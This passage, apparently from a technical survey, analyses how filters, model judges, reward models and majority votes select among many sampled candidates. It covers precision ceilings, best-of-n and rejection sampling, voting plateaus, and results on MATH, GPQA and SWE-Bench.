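A leaky filter also cuts off the long, slow rise in coverage on benchmarks with many hard tasks. On a task with a solve rate of 0.001, coverage takes hundreds of draws to reach 50%. But if f is 0.1, the filter accepts a wrong candidate after about ten draws on average, usually long before the model produces a correct one.

Because s is a weighted average of t and f, it is at least 0.1 on every task if both t and f are. Each draw then removes at least a tenth of the remaining gap between selected accuracy and its ceiling, and less than 1% of the gap is left after 50 draws. Selected accuracy can keep rising for much longer if f is close to zero on many tasks.

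### Stopping at the first acceptance

If the program picks at random among the accepted candidates, further draws don't help once the filter has accepted one, because the chance that the submission is correct is a/s whether the pool has one survivor or fifty. The program can therefore stop at the first acceptance. Without a limit on n, it makes 1/s draws on average, as Dorner and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues both derive. In the example with f = 0.1 and a limit of 20, it makes 3.8 draws on average instead of 20, and its submission still has a 69% chance of being correct. However, drawing candidates one at a time is slower than drawing them in parallel, and stopping early gives up extra survivors that a scorer or a vote could have used.

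The success formula can be rewritten to show where the diminishing returns come from:

selected accuracy = a × average number of draws made

Every draw the program makes has the same 18% chance of producing a correct submission. Later draws add less only because the program rarely gets to them. It needs an 11th draw on 4.9% of runs, so allowing one raises the overall chance of a correct submission by 0.9 percentage points.

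All this applies to a single task with known rates. When tasks vary in difficulty, a candidate accepted after many rejections is less likely to be correct than one accepted early, because the task is probably hard.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with extra tests. The solve rate is 0.87 on the easy 58% of tasks and 0.13 on the rest. The filter accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for tasks on which only one candidate in N passes. The expected share of false accepts on these tasks rises with N.

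More attempts still raise selected accuracy in this model, from 56% with one attempt to a ceiling of 72%. But the share of tasks that end in a wrong submission rises from 11% to 28%. If a wrong submission loses as much value as a correct one gains, stopping after two attempts is best even if sampling uses no resources. If it loses twice as much, one attempt is best.

### What false rejections cost

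If the filter never accepts a wrong candidate, rejecting correct ones slows the search but leaves the success ceiling at 100%. With f = 0 and a solve rate of 0.2, cutting t from 0.9 to 0.45 raises the number of draws needed for 86% success from 10 to 21.

If the filter accepts any wrong candidates, the ceiling is below 100%, even if it also accepts every correct one. False rejections lower this ceiling, which depends on t/f, but don't create it alone. When the filter rejects more correct candidates, it takes more samples to find one that passes, which gives wrong candidates more chances to pass first. With f = 0.1, the same cut in t lowers the ceiling from 69% to 53%.

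In the worst case, a filter rejects every correct candidate for a task, for instance because one of its tests has the wrong expected output. Any candidate that passes is then wrong, so drawing more candidates can't help. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unclear whether it happens in practice.

### When asking the judges again lowers precision

A model judge may accept a candidate on one call and reject it on the next. One remedy is to call the judge an odd number of times, k, and take the majority verdict. If the calls were independent, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a majority of three would accept 97.2% of correct candidates and 2.8% of wrong ones. At a solve rate of 0.2, this would raise the ceiling from 69% to 90%.

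But a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once is likely to accept it again. Iyengar therefore gives each candidate its own acceptance probability, q, and treats calls to the judge as independent only given q. With enough calls, the majority vote accepts every candidate with q above one half and rejects every candidate with q below it. Voting removes the randomness of single verdicts, but it also means that a wrong answer the judge accepts on 75% of calls nearly always passes.

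Let T_k and F_k be the true and false accept rates of a majority of k calls. The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so k calls lower it relative to a single call exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

Precision falls only when the majority vote increases false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts.

Iyengar illustrates both outcomes with a solve rate of 0.4. Of the wrong candidates, 60% have q = 0.75 and the rest have q = 0.05, so the false accept rate is 0.47 with one call and 0.60 with unlimited calls. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct candidates and never accepts the other 10%, voting leaves the true accept rate at 0.9, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If every correct candidate instead has q = 0.6, voting raises the true accept rate from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

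The same condition applies to a panel of different judges when q is the fraction of judges that accept a candidate. Judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine models carried about as much information as two independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates about 3.5 votes for ten other judges. These estimates don't show whether a panel has a higher ceiling than one judge, because that depends on how many wrong candidates and how many correct ones a majority of the panel accepts.

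Requiring unanimity can work where a majority vote fails. In Iyengar's first case, accepting a candidate only if all three calls accept it cuts the false accept rate from 0.47 to 0.25 and leaves the true accept rate at 0.9. This raises the ceiling from 56% to 70%. In the second case, the same rule accepts only 22% of correct candidates, and the ceiling falls from 46% to 36%.

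## What theory says when survivors differ in quality

Survivors can differ in quality between tasks or within one pool. Either difference can make a larger pool worse than a smaller one, even if sampling took no compute.

### Survivors on easy and hard tasks

Suppose a model has a solve rate of 50% on half of its tasks and 1% on the other half. On every task, the filter accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. A random survivor is then correct 95% of the time on an easy task but only 15% of the time on a hard one.

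The table below shows the results of applying the success formula to each half and averaging. Net reward is 1 for a correct submission, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no submission.

| Pool size n | Selected accuracy | Wrong submissions | Share of submissions that are correct | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 4% | 86% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 35% | 7% | 84% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 47% | 14% | 78% | 0.34 |
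| 10 | 51% | 22% | 70% | 0.29 |
| 20 | 53% | 32% | 62% | 0.20 |
| No limit | 55% | 45% | 55% | 0.10 |

Selected accuracy rises throughout the table, but submissions become less reliable. After five draws, 96% of easy tasks have a survivor, compared with 26% of hard ones, so nearly all submissions added after that are for hard tasks, where most survivors are wrong.

An audit that combined the survivors from all tasks would not show this decline. About 86% of them would be correct at any pool size, because increasing n multiplies the expected number of survivors by the same factor on both kinds of task.

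### Why the best pool size can be finite

The next draw matters only if the filter has rejected all n earlier candidates, which happens with probability (1 − s)^n. As before, a is the chance that a candidate is correct and accepted, and s is the total chance of acceptance. Let b = f(1 − p) be the chance that a candidate is wrong and accepted, and let c be the cost of a wrong submission relative to the value of a correct one. On one task, the next draw then changes the expected net reward by

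(a − cb) × (1 − s)^n

With c = 1, that is 0.425 × 0.525^n on an easy task and −0.0405 × 0.9415^n on a hard one. The gain on easy tasks starts out ten times as large as the loss on hard ones but shrinks much faster. After four draws the two are almost equal, so the fifth draw is barely worth making and later draws are not. A candidate that first passes on the fifth draw is correct 50.3% of the time, compared with 40% for one that first passes on the sixth.

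If all tasks had the same a and s, the sign of a − cb would never change, so either every draw would help or every draw would hurt. A draw helps when precision exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1. A finite best pool size above zero therefore requires some tasks with precision above that threshold and some with precision below it.

The best pool size depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong submission. If the penalty is twice the reward for a correct submission, the best pool size drops from five to three. If it is more than about six times the reward, it is better to submit nothing. If it is less than about a fifth of the reward, even submissions on hard tasks are worth making on average, and there is no upper limit on the best pool size.

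In Stroebl and colleagues' model with easy and hard tasks, the best number of attempts is similarly small, at no more than three. It drops to zero for almost all the language models they consider when the penalty for a wrong submission is ten times the reward for a correct one. Their measurements on code, discussed later, also support using small pools.

But these limits apply to a rule that ignores how many candidates passed. They arise because the rule treats a lone survivor the same as one of several. In the example, the filter accepts about 48% of candidates on easy tasks and 6% on hard ones. If the program draws ten candidates and submits a random survivor only when at least two pass, the net reward is 0.40, higher than any entry in the table. With very large pools, the number of survivors would distinguish easy tasks from hard ones almost perfectly, and the net reward could approach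 0.45.

Real tasks span a range of difficulty rather than falling into two groups, and the filter's accept rates can vary with difficulty too. Iyengar found that a model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues. If the false accept rate f in the example were 0.02 on hard tasks instead of 0.05, precision on those tasks would rise from 15% to 31%. A single rate averaged over all tasks would hide that difference.

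### Choosing the top-scoring survivor

Within one pool, a scorer helps only if correct and wrong survivors have different score distributions. If the distributions are the same, the top-ranked survivor is as likely to be correct as a random one.

A scorer can be less useful within a pool than its results across a benchmark suggest. Iyengar examined a model's scores for attempted fixes on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Across the whole benchmark, a correct attempt outscored a wrong one 79% of the time, but among attempts at the same issue, only 75% of the time. The scores partly reflected how easy each issue was, which doesn't help in choosing between attempts at the same issue.

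To see what a larger pool does, suppose a judge gives each survivor one of three scores:

| Score | Share of survivors | Precision at that score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 25% |
| High | 45% | 70% |
| Perfect | 5% | 40% |

The perfect scores might include a few polished but wrong answers that the judge finds especially convincing. Iyengar gives a formula for this case, with ties broken at random:

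accuracy = sum over score levels of (chance that this is the highest level present) × (precision at this level)

The chance that a given quality level is the highest among the survivors is R^n − R₋^n, where n is the number of survivors rather than of all candidates, R is the share of survivors at or below that level, and R₋ is the share strictly below it.

A random survivor is correct 46% of the time. Taking the top scorer among five survivors raises accuracy to 62%, mostly because the pool almost always contains a high-scoring survivor. With 20 survivors, accuracy falls to 51% because 64% of pools contain a perfect score. As n grows without limit, accuracy approaches 40%, which is worse than choosing at random.

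The limit for a random pick is the average precision of all survivors, while the limit for the top scorer is the precision at the top of the score range. When scores are continuous, Iyengar proves the top-scorer limit only if precision approaches a single value at the top. He treats which limit is higher as an empirical question.

Filtering first can raise the odds that the top-scoring candidate is correct. If acceptance doesn't depend on score among correct candidates or among wrong ones, the filter multiplies the odds of being correct by t/f at every score level. That improves the choice for any given number of survivors. However, it can't raise the limit if precision falls to zero at the highest scores, because multiplying odds of zero by t/f still gives zero. To help in that case, the filter has to reject the particular wrong candidates that score highest.

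### The contest between the highest scores

Yano and colleagues describe top-score selection as a contest between correct and wrong candidates. A pool of n candidates contains about np correct ones and n(1 − p) wrong ones, and the program submits a correct answer when the best correct candidate scores higher than the best wrong one. In a large pool, the outcome depends only on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

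The first step, from one candidate to two, depends on something else. Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. The second candidate changes the result only if one of the two is correct and the other is wrong, so

gain from the second candidate = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

This is positive whenever A is above one half. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, A exceeds one half when correct candidates have the higher mean. In large pools, however, the top-scoring candidate comes from the distribution with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means, or from the one with the higher mean if the standard deviations are equal.

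Yano and colleagues combine the first step with the long run to get four patterns. For normal scores they are:

| Higher mean score | Wider spread of scores | From n = 1 to n = 2 | As n grows without limit | Typical shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises | Towards 100% | Steady improvement |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls | Towards 100% | Falls, then recovers |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises | Towards 0% | Rises, then falls |
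| Wrong | Wrong | Falls | Towards 0% | Steady decline |

The most misleading pattern is the one in which quality rises and then falls as the pool grows, because tests with small pools make the scorer look reliable. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. In a large enough pool, picking the highest-scoring candidate selects for the scorer's mistakes.

The approach also applies to non-normal scores. With heavy-tailed scores, for example, accuracy can keep improving as the pool grows, as long as correct candidates have the heavier upper tail.

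### Estimating where the decline starts

To estimate the turning point, Yano and colleagues use the rough approximation that the best of n normal scores is the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Let correct scores have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and let wrong ones have μ_w and σ_w. The two best scores are then equal when

μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives the crossover

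n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

The formula applies when correct candidates have the higher mean and wrong ones have the wider spread. With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 259 for a spread gap of 0.3 and about 7 for a spread gap of 0.5. The exponent contains the squared ratio of the two gaps, so small errors in estimating the spreads can change n* greatly.

Yano and colleagues point out that the formula gives a rough scale for the turning point, not the exact best pool size. It leaves out the solve rate, and √(2 ln n) overstates the best score, especially in small pools. They report that n* agreed well with the observed peak in simulations with normal scores.

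The agreement isn't always close. The table below comes from numerical integration with a solve rate of 0.5, a mean gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct scores.

| Pool size n | Accuracy, spread gap 0.3 | Accuracy, spread gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 61% |
| 100 | 68% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 21% |

With the larger spread gap, accuracy peaks at around five candidates, close to the n* of 7. With the smaller gap, it peaks at around 15, far below the n* of 259. The peak comes early because precision is highest at a score about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean wrong score, then falls. Accuracy begins to drop once the top score in a typical pool passes that point, long before wrong candidates are selected most of the time. Still, the drop is gradual, from 71% at 15 candidates to 64% at 259.

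Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model, using several reward models. In 71% of the cases they report, correct responses had the higher mean score and wrong ones the wider spread, the combination that in theory produces the rise-and-fall pattern. Wrong responses had the higher mean in 11% of cases.

Accuracy may fall less often in practice than the 71% suggests. In some of those cases, wrong answers' scores are only slightly more spread out, so the predicted decline would begin only in impossibly large pools. The standard deviation also reflects both tails, but only the upper tail affects which response is chosen. For responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail in 10 of 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, so part of their extra spread came from very low scores, which are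 never selected. The frequency tables show that the conditions for an eventual decline are common, but finding out when it begins requires measuring accuracy.

A person using best-of-n doesn't know which candidates are correct, so they can't measure the four means and spreads. Yano and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled scores and use the estimates to turn n* into a stopping rule. A later section covers how well the rule works.

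### What an ROC curve adds

Dorner and colleagues analyse top-score selection without assuming a particular score distribution. They use the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, which plots a scorer's true accept rate against its false accept rate at each acceptance threshold.

Suppose a program accepts every candidate that scores above some cut-off. With the strictest cut-off it accepts nothing, so t and f are both 0. As the cut-off falls, both rates rise until the program accepts everything and both are 1. The ROC curve plots t against f across all cut-offs. Its slope at each point shows how many times as common the cut-off score is among correct candidates as among wrong ones.

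The curve is *concave* if its slope never increases as the cut-off falls, which means that a candidate with a higher score is always at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score. The judge with three scores has a non-concave curve because its perfect scores are less reliable than its high ones. Normally distributed scores also give a non-concave curve when the scores of wrong candidates are more spread out than those of correct ones.

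For best-of-n, Dorner and colleagues derive an exact formula:

accuracy at n = 1 − (1 − p) × n ∫ ψ(f)^(n−1) df, with f running from 0 to 1

Here ψ(f) is the chance that a random candidate scores below the cut-off whose false accept rate is f. The term after the minus sign is the chance that a wrong candidate wins. Any of the n candidates can be that winner, provided that it is wrong, which has probability 1 − p, and that the other n − 1 all score below it. The formula depends only on the solve rate and the ROC curve, so two scorers with the same curve have the same accuracy at every n. If the curve is concave, accuracy never falls as n grows.

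### Drawing until a score is high enough

A program with a scorer can also stop at the first candidate that scores above a cut-off. Dorner and colleagues call this *rejection sampling*. They prove that if the scorer's ROC curve is concave, this method is at least as accurate as best-of-n with the same average number of draws.

The filter from the earlier example, with p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, can be treated as giving each candidate a score of 0 or 1. Rejection sampling then reaches the 69% ceiling with 3.8 draws on average, while best-of-4 is correct only 49% of the time. In best-of-4, no candidate passes 30% of the time, and the program has to submit a rejected one. Rejection sampling often stops after one or two draws, which leaves more of the budget for cases where the first candidates fail.

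This advantage disappears as the budget grows. If the ROC curve is smooth near its starting point and begins at t = 0, both methods approach the same limit:

odds at the limit = p/(1 − p) × slope of the ROC curve where f = 0

The slope replaces t/f in the precision ceiling for a pass/fail filter. If the curve instead starts above zero, meaning some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, both methods can reach 100%.

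Dorner and colleagues checked these predictions by sampling and scoring 1,000 responses to each of a few mathematics questions. The predicted curves fit closely. On the full GSM8K test set and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rejection sampling also did better at low budgets, and the difference disappeared at higher ones. The theorem covers only a single question, so it doesn't guarantee these benchmark results.

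Rejection sampling is slower than parallel sampling and requires the user to set a cut-off in advance. With a strict cut-off, the program can keep drawing samples for a long time on a hard question.

Mukherjee and colleagues add a limit on how far selection may shift the distribution of answers away from the model's own. This limit, which they call "coverage", is unrelated to pass@n. They find that rejection-type methods work better when the limit is tight and best-of-n methods work better when it is loose. Loosening the limit beyond a certain point brings no improvement.

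### Why small pools say little about large ones

The ROC curve also shows why extrapolation fails. The gain from a second candidate depends on A, the area under the whole curve, but the limit depends only on the slope at the very start. The curve can have almost any slope over a tiny stretch there without noticeably changing the area.

For example, the scorer in the right-hand column of the accuracy table gives best-of-2 an accuracy of about 61%. A second scorer, whose scores for correct and wrong candidates have equal spreads and means 0.78 standard deviations apart, gives the same accuracy. As n grows, best-of-n accuracy approaches 0% with the first scorer and 100% with the second.

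Dorner and colleagues' pessimistic result for scorers with a cut-off therefore has a counterpart for best-of-n. Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a decline, but it doesn't give a useful upper bound.

Labelled candidates are again a better guide than the accuracy curve, but they provide little information about the extreme upper tail. The winner among 1,000 candidates usually scores in the top 0.1% or so, and a labelled sample of 1,000 contains only about one candidate in that range.

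### What the results assume

All these results, like the success formula, assume independent draws on each task. Candidates that extend the same partial answer are not independent. In an extreme case, a pool of 100 candidates made up of 20 independent answers, each copied five times, has the same chance of producing a correct submission as a pool of just those 20. Iyengar warns that ignoring this kind of dependence may bias predictions, especially for large pools.

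The results for top-score selection also require a task with right and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. Candidate essays, for example, don't divide sharply into correct and wrong ones, so there is no pair of tails to compare or ROC curve to draw.

The shape of the upper tail is the hardest assumption to check, and it can matter even in small pools. Iyengar predicted the accuracy of top-score selection on SWE-Bench Verified with pools of at most 16 attempts. The prediction was about 5 points too high with tails taken from the data and about 7 points too low with normal tails.

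## Experiments comparing coverage with selection by votes, judges and reward models

Researchers can use tasks with known answers to measure how much accuracy a real selector loses, which can't be derived from theory. They draw a large pool of candidates for each task and label each one right or wrong. They compute coverage from the labels, then have a selector choose from the same pool without seeing the labels. Because coverage and the selector's accuracy come from the same candidates, the gap between them is due to selection alone.

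### Ten thousand solutions per problem

The models Brown and colleagues tested in 2024 are now old, but other researchers still reanalyse the solutions the team released. The team used 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 130 MATH problems written in Lean, the programming problems of CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. On SWE-bench Lite, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts per issue. On the other benchmarks, they drew 10,000 solutions per problem from each of two Llama-3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

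Coverage rose on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some of the steepest increases came from additional runs with very weak models. For example, Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% within 10,000.

The Lean and programming benchmarks come with automatic checks, so Brown and colleagues tested selection on GSM8K and MATH. They compared three selectors: a majority vote, the highest score from the reward model ArmoRM, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. For each pool size, they averaged the results over 100 random subsets of the 10,000 solutions.

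All three selectors improved at first and then levelled off. Brown and colleagues put the plateau at about 100 candidates in one passage and at several hundred in another. With the smaller Llama model on MATH, the largest gain by any selector between 100 and 10,000 candidates was from 40.5% to 41.4%, while coverage rose by more than 15 points. Iyengar finds that majority voting on the same solutions stays near 43%, against coverage of 98%, so the vote returned a wrong answer on more than half of the problems even though the pool contained a correct one.

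Although ArmoRM ranked highly on the reasoning section of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, it evidently couldn't find a rare correct solution among thousands of wrong ones.

### Why voting stalls

As the pool grows, the share of candidates giving each answer settles at the model's own probability for that answer. The vote therefore settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, and its accuracy on a benchmark approaches a fixed limit:

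limit of vote accuracy = share of tasks whose most common answer is correct

Bay and Yearick call this the modal ceiling. It doesn't depend on pool size, and a correct answer that appears in 1% of draws raises coverage without affecting the ceiling.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A vote among 11 draws is right 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time, even though coverage is already above 99% at 11 draws. But if the model gives the correct answer only 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, a large enough vote is almost always right.

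Bay and Yearick measured where the vote settles on two benchmarks. The table adds Iyengar's figure for MATH.

| Benchmark | Model | Largest pool | Coverage | Vote accuracy at the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 97% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 88% | 45% |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 98% | About 43% |

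On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy had nearly plateaued by 64 candidates. Only 20% of the problems had a solve rate above one half, so more than half of the problems the vote got right were ones the model usually got wrong. The model's wrong answers on those problems were scattered enough that the correct answer still got the most votes.

Bay and Yearick relate how quickly voting settles to the *effective number of answers*, 1/Σq², where q is the probability of each answer, summed over all answers. Ten equally likely answers give a value of ten. On MATH-500 the median was about 13, even though each problem had 256 draws. They suggest that voting gains little once the number of draws exceeds a small multiple of the effective number.

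That is a reasonable guide for a typical problem, but a problem whose two leading answers are almost equally likely needs many more draws. If their probabilities are 30% and 28%, the expected lead is as large as its own standard deviation only after about 1,450 draws. The effective number of answers gives little information about such a case because it depends on how concentrated all the answers are, not on the gap between the top two.

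Bay and Yearick prove that on any problem whose most common answer is wrong, vote accuracy eventually falls to zero. Their measured benchmark averages level off without clearly declining, which is compatible with the proof because losses on some problems can cancel gains on others. Bay and Yearick also cite *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), which found that vote accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of calls grows, because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems.

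Bay and Yearick propose raising the plateau by making the answers more varied, for instance by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. They describe an experiment to test this but haven't run it. More variety would help only where it puts the correct answer ahead of the leading wrong one.

### How much coverage comes from guessing

High coverage can also overstate what a model knows. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) compared repeated sampling with a method that ignores the question and, given k attempts, submits the k most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set.

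The experiment used Brown and colleagues' 128 MATH problems and up to 1,000 attempts. Every Pythia model had lower coverage than the list of frequent answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% coverage, against 73% for the list. But drawing only ten answers from the model and filling the other 990 attempts from the list gave 91%, which is most of the benefit of 1,000 draws.

Yona and colleagues express the gain over guessing as

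normalized coverage = (model's coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage)

This is (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.89, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 1,000 attempts. It is negative for the Pythia models.

They also tested 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a benchmark of short factual questions about people, places and other entities. For each question, they guessed the most frequent training-set answers to questions of the same type. With enough attempts, these guesses had higher coverage than the models, because some types of question have few possible answers and are hard for the models.

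The comparison slightly favours guessing, since the list never repeats an answer and a model often does. It still shows that reaching a correct final answer is weak evidence of ability when there are few plausible answers. Multiple-choice tests are the extreme case, because four different guesses always include the right answer to a four-option question. The problem is much less serious for programs and formal proofs, because they are long and nobody can list the likely correct ones. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline doesn't directly apply to long or free-form outputs, although they expect most of their observations to carry over.

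If a candidate reaches the right number through nonsensical reasoning, it counts toward coverage, but a verifier that checks the reasoning has no good basis for choosing it. Any verifier that doesn't already know the answer may therefore be unable to close part of the 55-point gap between coverage and selection on MATH.

The share of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning depends on the model. Yona and colleagues read ten Pythia-12B solutions to MATH problems that ended in the correct answer, and nine had faulty reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and judged the reasoning sound in 96. However, only 15 of the 105 came from problems that the model solved 10% of the time or less. Neither check covers rare successes by a capable model on hard MATH problems, which account for much of the gap between coverage and selection on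 MATH.

### What model judges accept

Iyengar studied model judges using a public dataset with questions from MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, the dataset contains 100 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts on those answers from eight model judges. He treated each judge call as a verdict from one of the eight judges chosen at random.

On MATH-500, a single judge call accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

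Taking the majority of nine calls raised the true accept rate to 95.5% and the false accept rate to 53.4%. Selected accuracy changed by −0.3 to +0.1 points, depending on pool size. The ratio of true to false accepts fell slightly. As derived earlier, repeated judging lowers precision when this ratio falls, but here the effect was too small to matter much.

On GPQA, using nine judge calls per candidate instead of one cut false accepts by a quarter and raised true accepts by 7%. Selected accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. These comparisons hold the pool size fixed but not the compute. If a judge call takes as much compute as generating an answer, generating 64 candidates and judging each nine times takes five times as much compute as generating them and judging each once.

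The GPQA data also show what goes wrong when someone assumes that the judges are equally reliable on every question. Iyengar predicted the gain from nine calls using average accept rates, and compared it with the gain he measured:

| Pool size | Measured gain (points) | Gain predicted from average accept rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

Predictions based on the averages had the right direction but were at least double the measured gain, because the judges' accept rates varied with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar used separate rates for each question in a small labelled sample, his predictions for other questions came within 0.2 points of the measured gain at every pool size.

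### Ranking the survivors

Iyengar also used the model that scored patches on SWE-Bench Verified as a filter, rejecting those whose estimated probability of being correct fell below a cut-off. With one attempt per issue, a cut-off of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected correct patch had no replacement. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch succeeded more often than picking at random among those above any cut-off he tried, so the patches that passed the filter were not all equally likely to be correct.

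A selection method that works well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. Weaver combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, its top-scoring answer was right 86% of the time with four candidates and 93% with 64, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, which tests science questions, its top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from using a single judge call as a filter.

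A good cut-off can also become unsuitable when the generating model changes. For 16 of the 19 reward models in the dataset, wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed a fixed cut-off more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Iyengar then set a separate cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers now passed more often for only nine of the 19 reward models, about what chance would produce. The better generator's answers had scored higher across the whole range, so the remedy was to reset the cut-off.

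### Stronger verifiers and pools of 128

These plateaus reflect the selectors that researchers tested, so a better verifier might make a larger pool worthwhile. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *AgentV-RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to check a solution twice, once forwards from the problem and once backwards from the answer. The model can run Python code to check calculations. The final score is the model's confidence that the solution is correct, averaged over the two passes.

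Zhang and colleagues drew 128 solutions per problem from another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave every verifier the same solutions. The table shows selected accuracy for five of the verifiers on MATH-500 and on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam questions.

| Scorer | MATH-500, n = 32 | MATH-500, n = 64 | MATH-500, n = 128 | Gaokao2023, n = 32 | Gaokao2023, n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
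| Two-pass verifier (4B) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% | 54.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 70.0% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.2% | 69.4% | 70.2% | 50.9% | 54.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 54.6% | 56.4% | 55.4% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 38.8% | 36.0% | 33.8% | 33.2% | 26.8% |

On MATH-500, the two-pass verifier was still improving between 64 and 128 candidates, while the untrained version of the same model had levelled off. The trained 4B verifier with 32 candidates also beat a 70B reward model with 128 candidates by more than 18 points. Even without Python, it reached 77.4% with 128 candidates, so most of its advantage came from training and from how it checks solutions.

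EurusPRM-Stage1 chose correct solutions less often as the pool grew. Other figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that a single random solution was correct on slightly under half of the MATH-500 problems, so selecting with this scorer was less accurate than choosing at random. Yano and colleagues' account of competing score tails predicts this steady decline when wrong answers dominate the highest scores.

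The evidence for larger pools is limited. The gain from 32 to 128 candidates on MATH-500 is 5.2 points, or 26 problems, and some other scorers moved up and down by two or three points between pool sizes. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the two-pass verifier went from 46.7% to 50% to 53.3%, a gain of one problem at each step. The verifier also wasn't the best scorer on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 95.4% with 128 candidates, compared with 93.3% for the verifier.

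Checking also takes a lot of compute. The verifier generated about 8,300 tokens per solution, so scoring 128 solutions takes roughly a million tokens per problem, about 800,000 of them for the last 96 candidates. Zhang and colleagues don't compare this with using the same compute on a stronger generator, and a user would need that comparison before choosing the larger pool.

### Small pools from strong agents

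In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different improvement on much smaller pools. A model judge usually reports one whole-number score, so many candidates tie. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the scores on a 20-point scale, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. They also compare candidates in pairs, repeat the evaluation, and score several aspects of correctness separately.

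In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. Both attempts produced a faster query, but only one had properly checked that the result was the same. A judge using a five-point scale tied the attempts in 88 of 100 evaluations and preferred the correct one in the other 12. With ties broken at random, it would choose correctly 56% of the time. The averaged 20-point score ranked the correct attempt higher in 77 evaluations and lower in 23.

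The method raised success rates on two software benchmarks for which Kwok and colleagues also report coverage. Terminal-Bench V2 tests agents on long tasks in a command-line environment.

| Benchmark | Pool size | Average single attempt | Selected accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Kwok and colleagues say that the verifier recovers a large portion of the possible improvement. By these figures, it recovered 38% of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection on Terminal-Bench V2, and 25% on SWE-Bench Verified. The three SWE-Bench attempts came from different models. The best of these models solved 76.8% of the issues by itself, so selecting with the verifier gained 1.4 points over using that model alone, or seven issues out of 500.

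The results show that better scoring helps even when the generating agent is already strong, but not that a pool of 100 would help more than a pool of five. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised the accuracy of pairwise comparisons only from 74.7% to 77.5%, and Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing gains to errors that recur on the harder examples. A larger pool has more candidates on which those errors can occur.

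### Proof checkers

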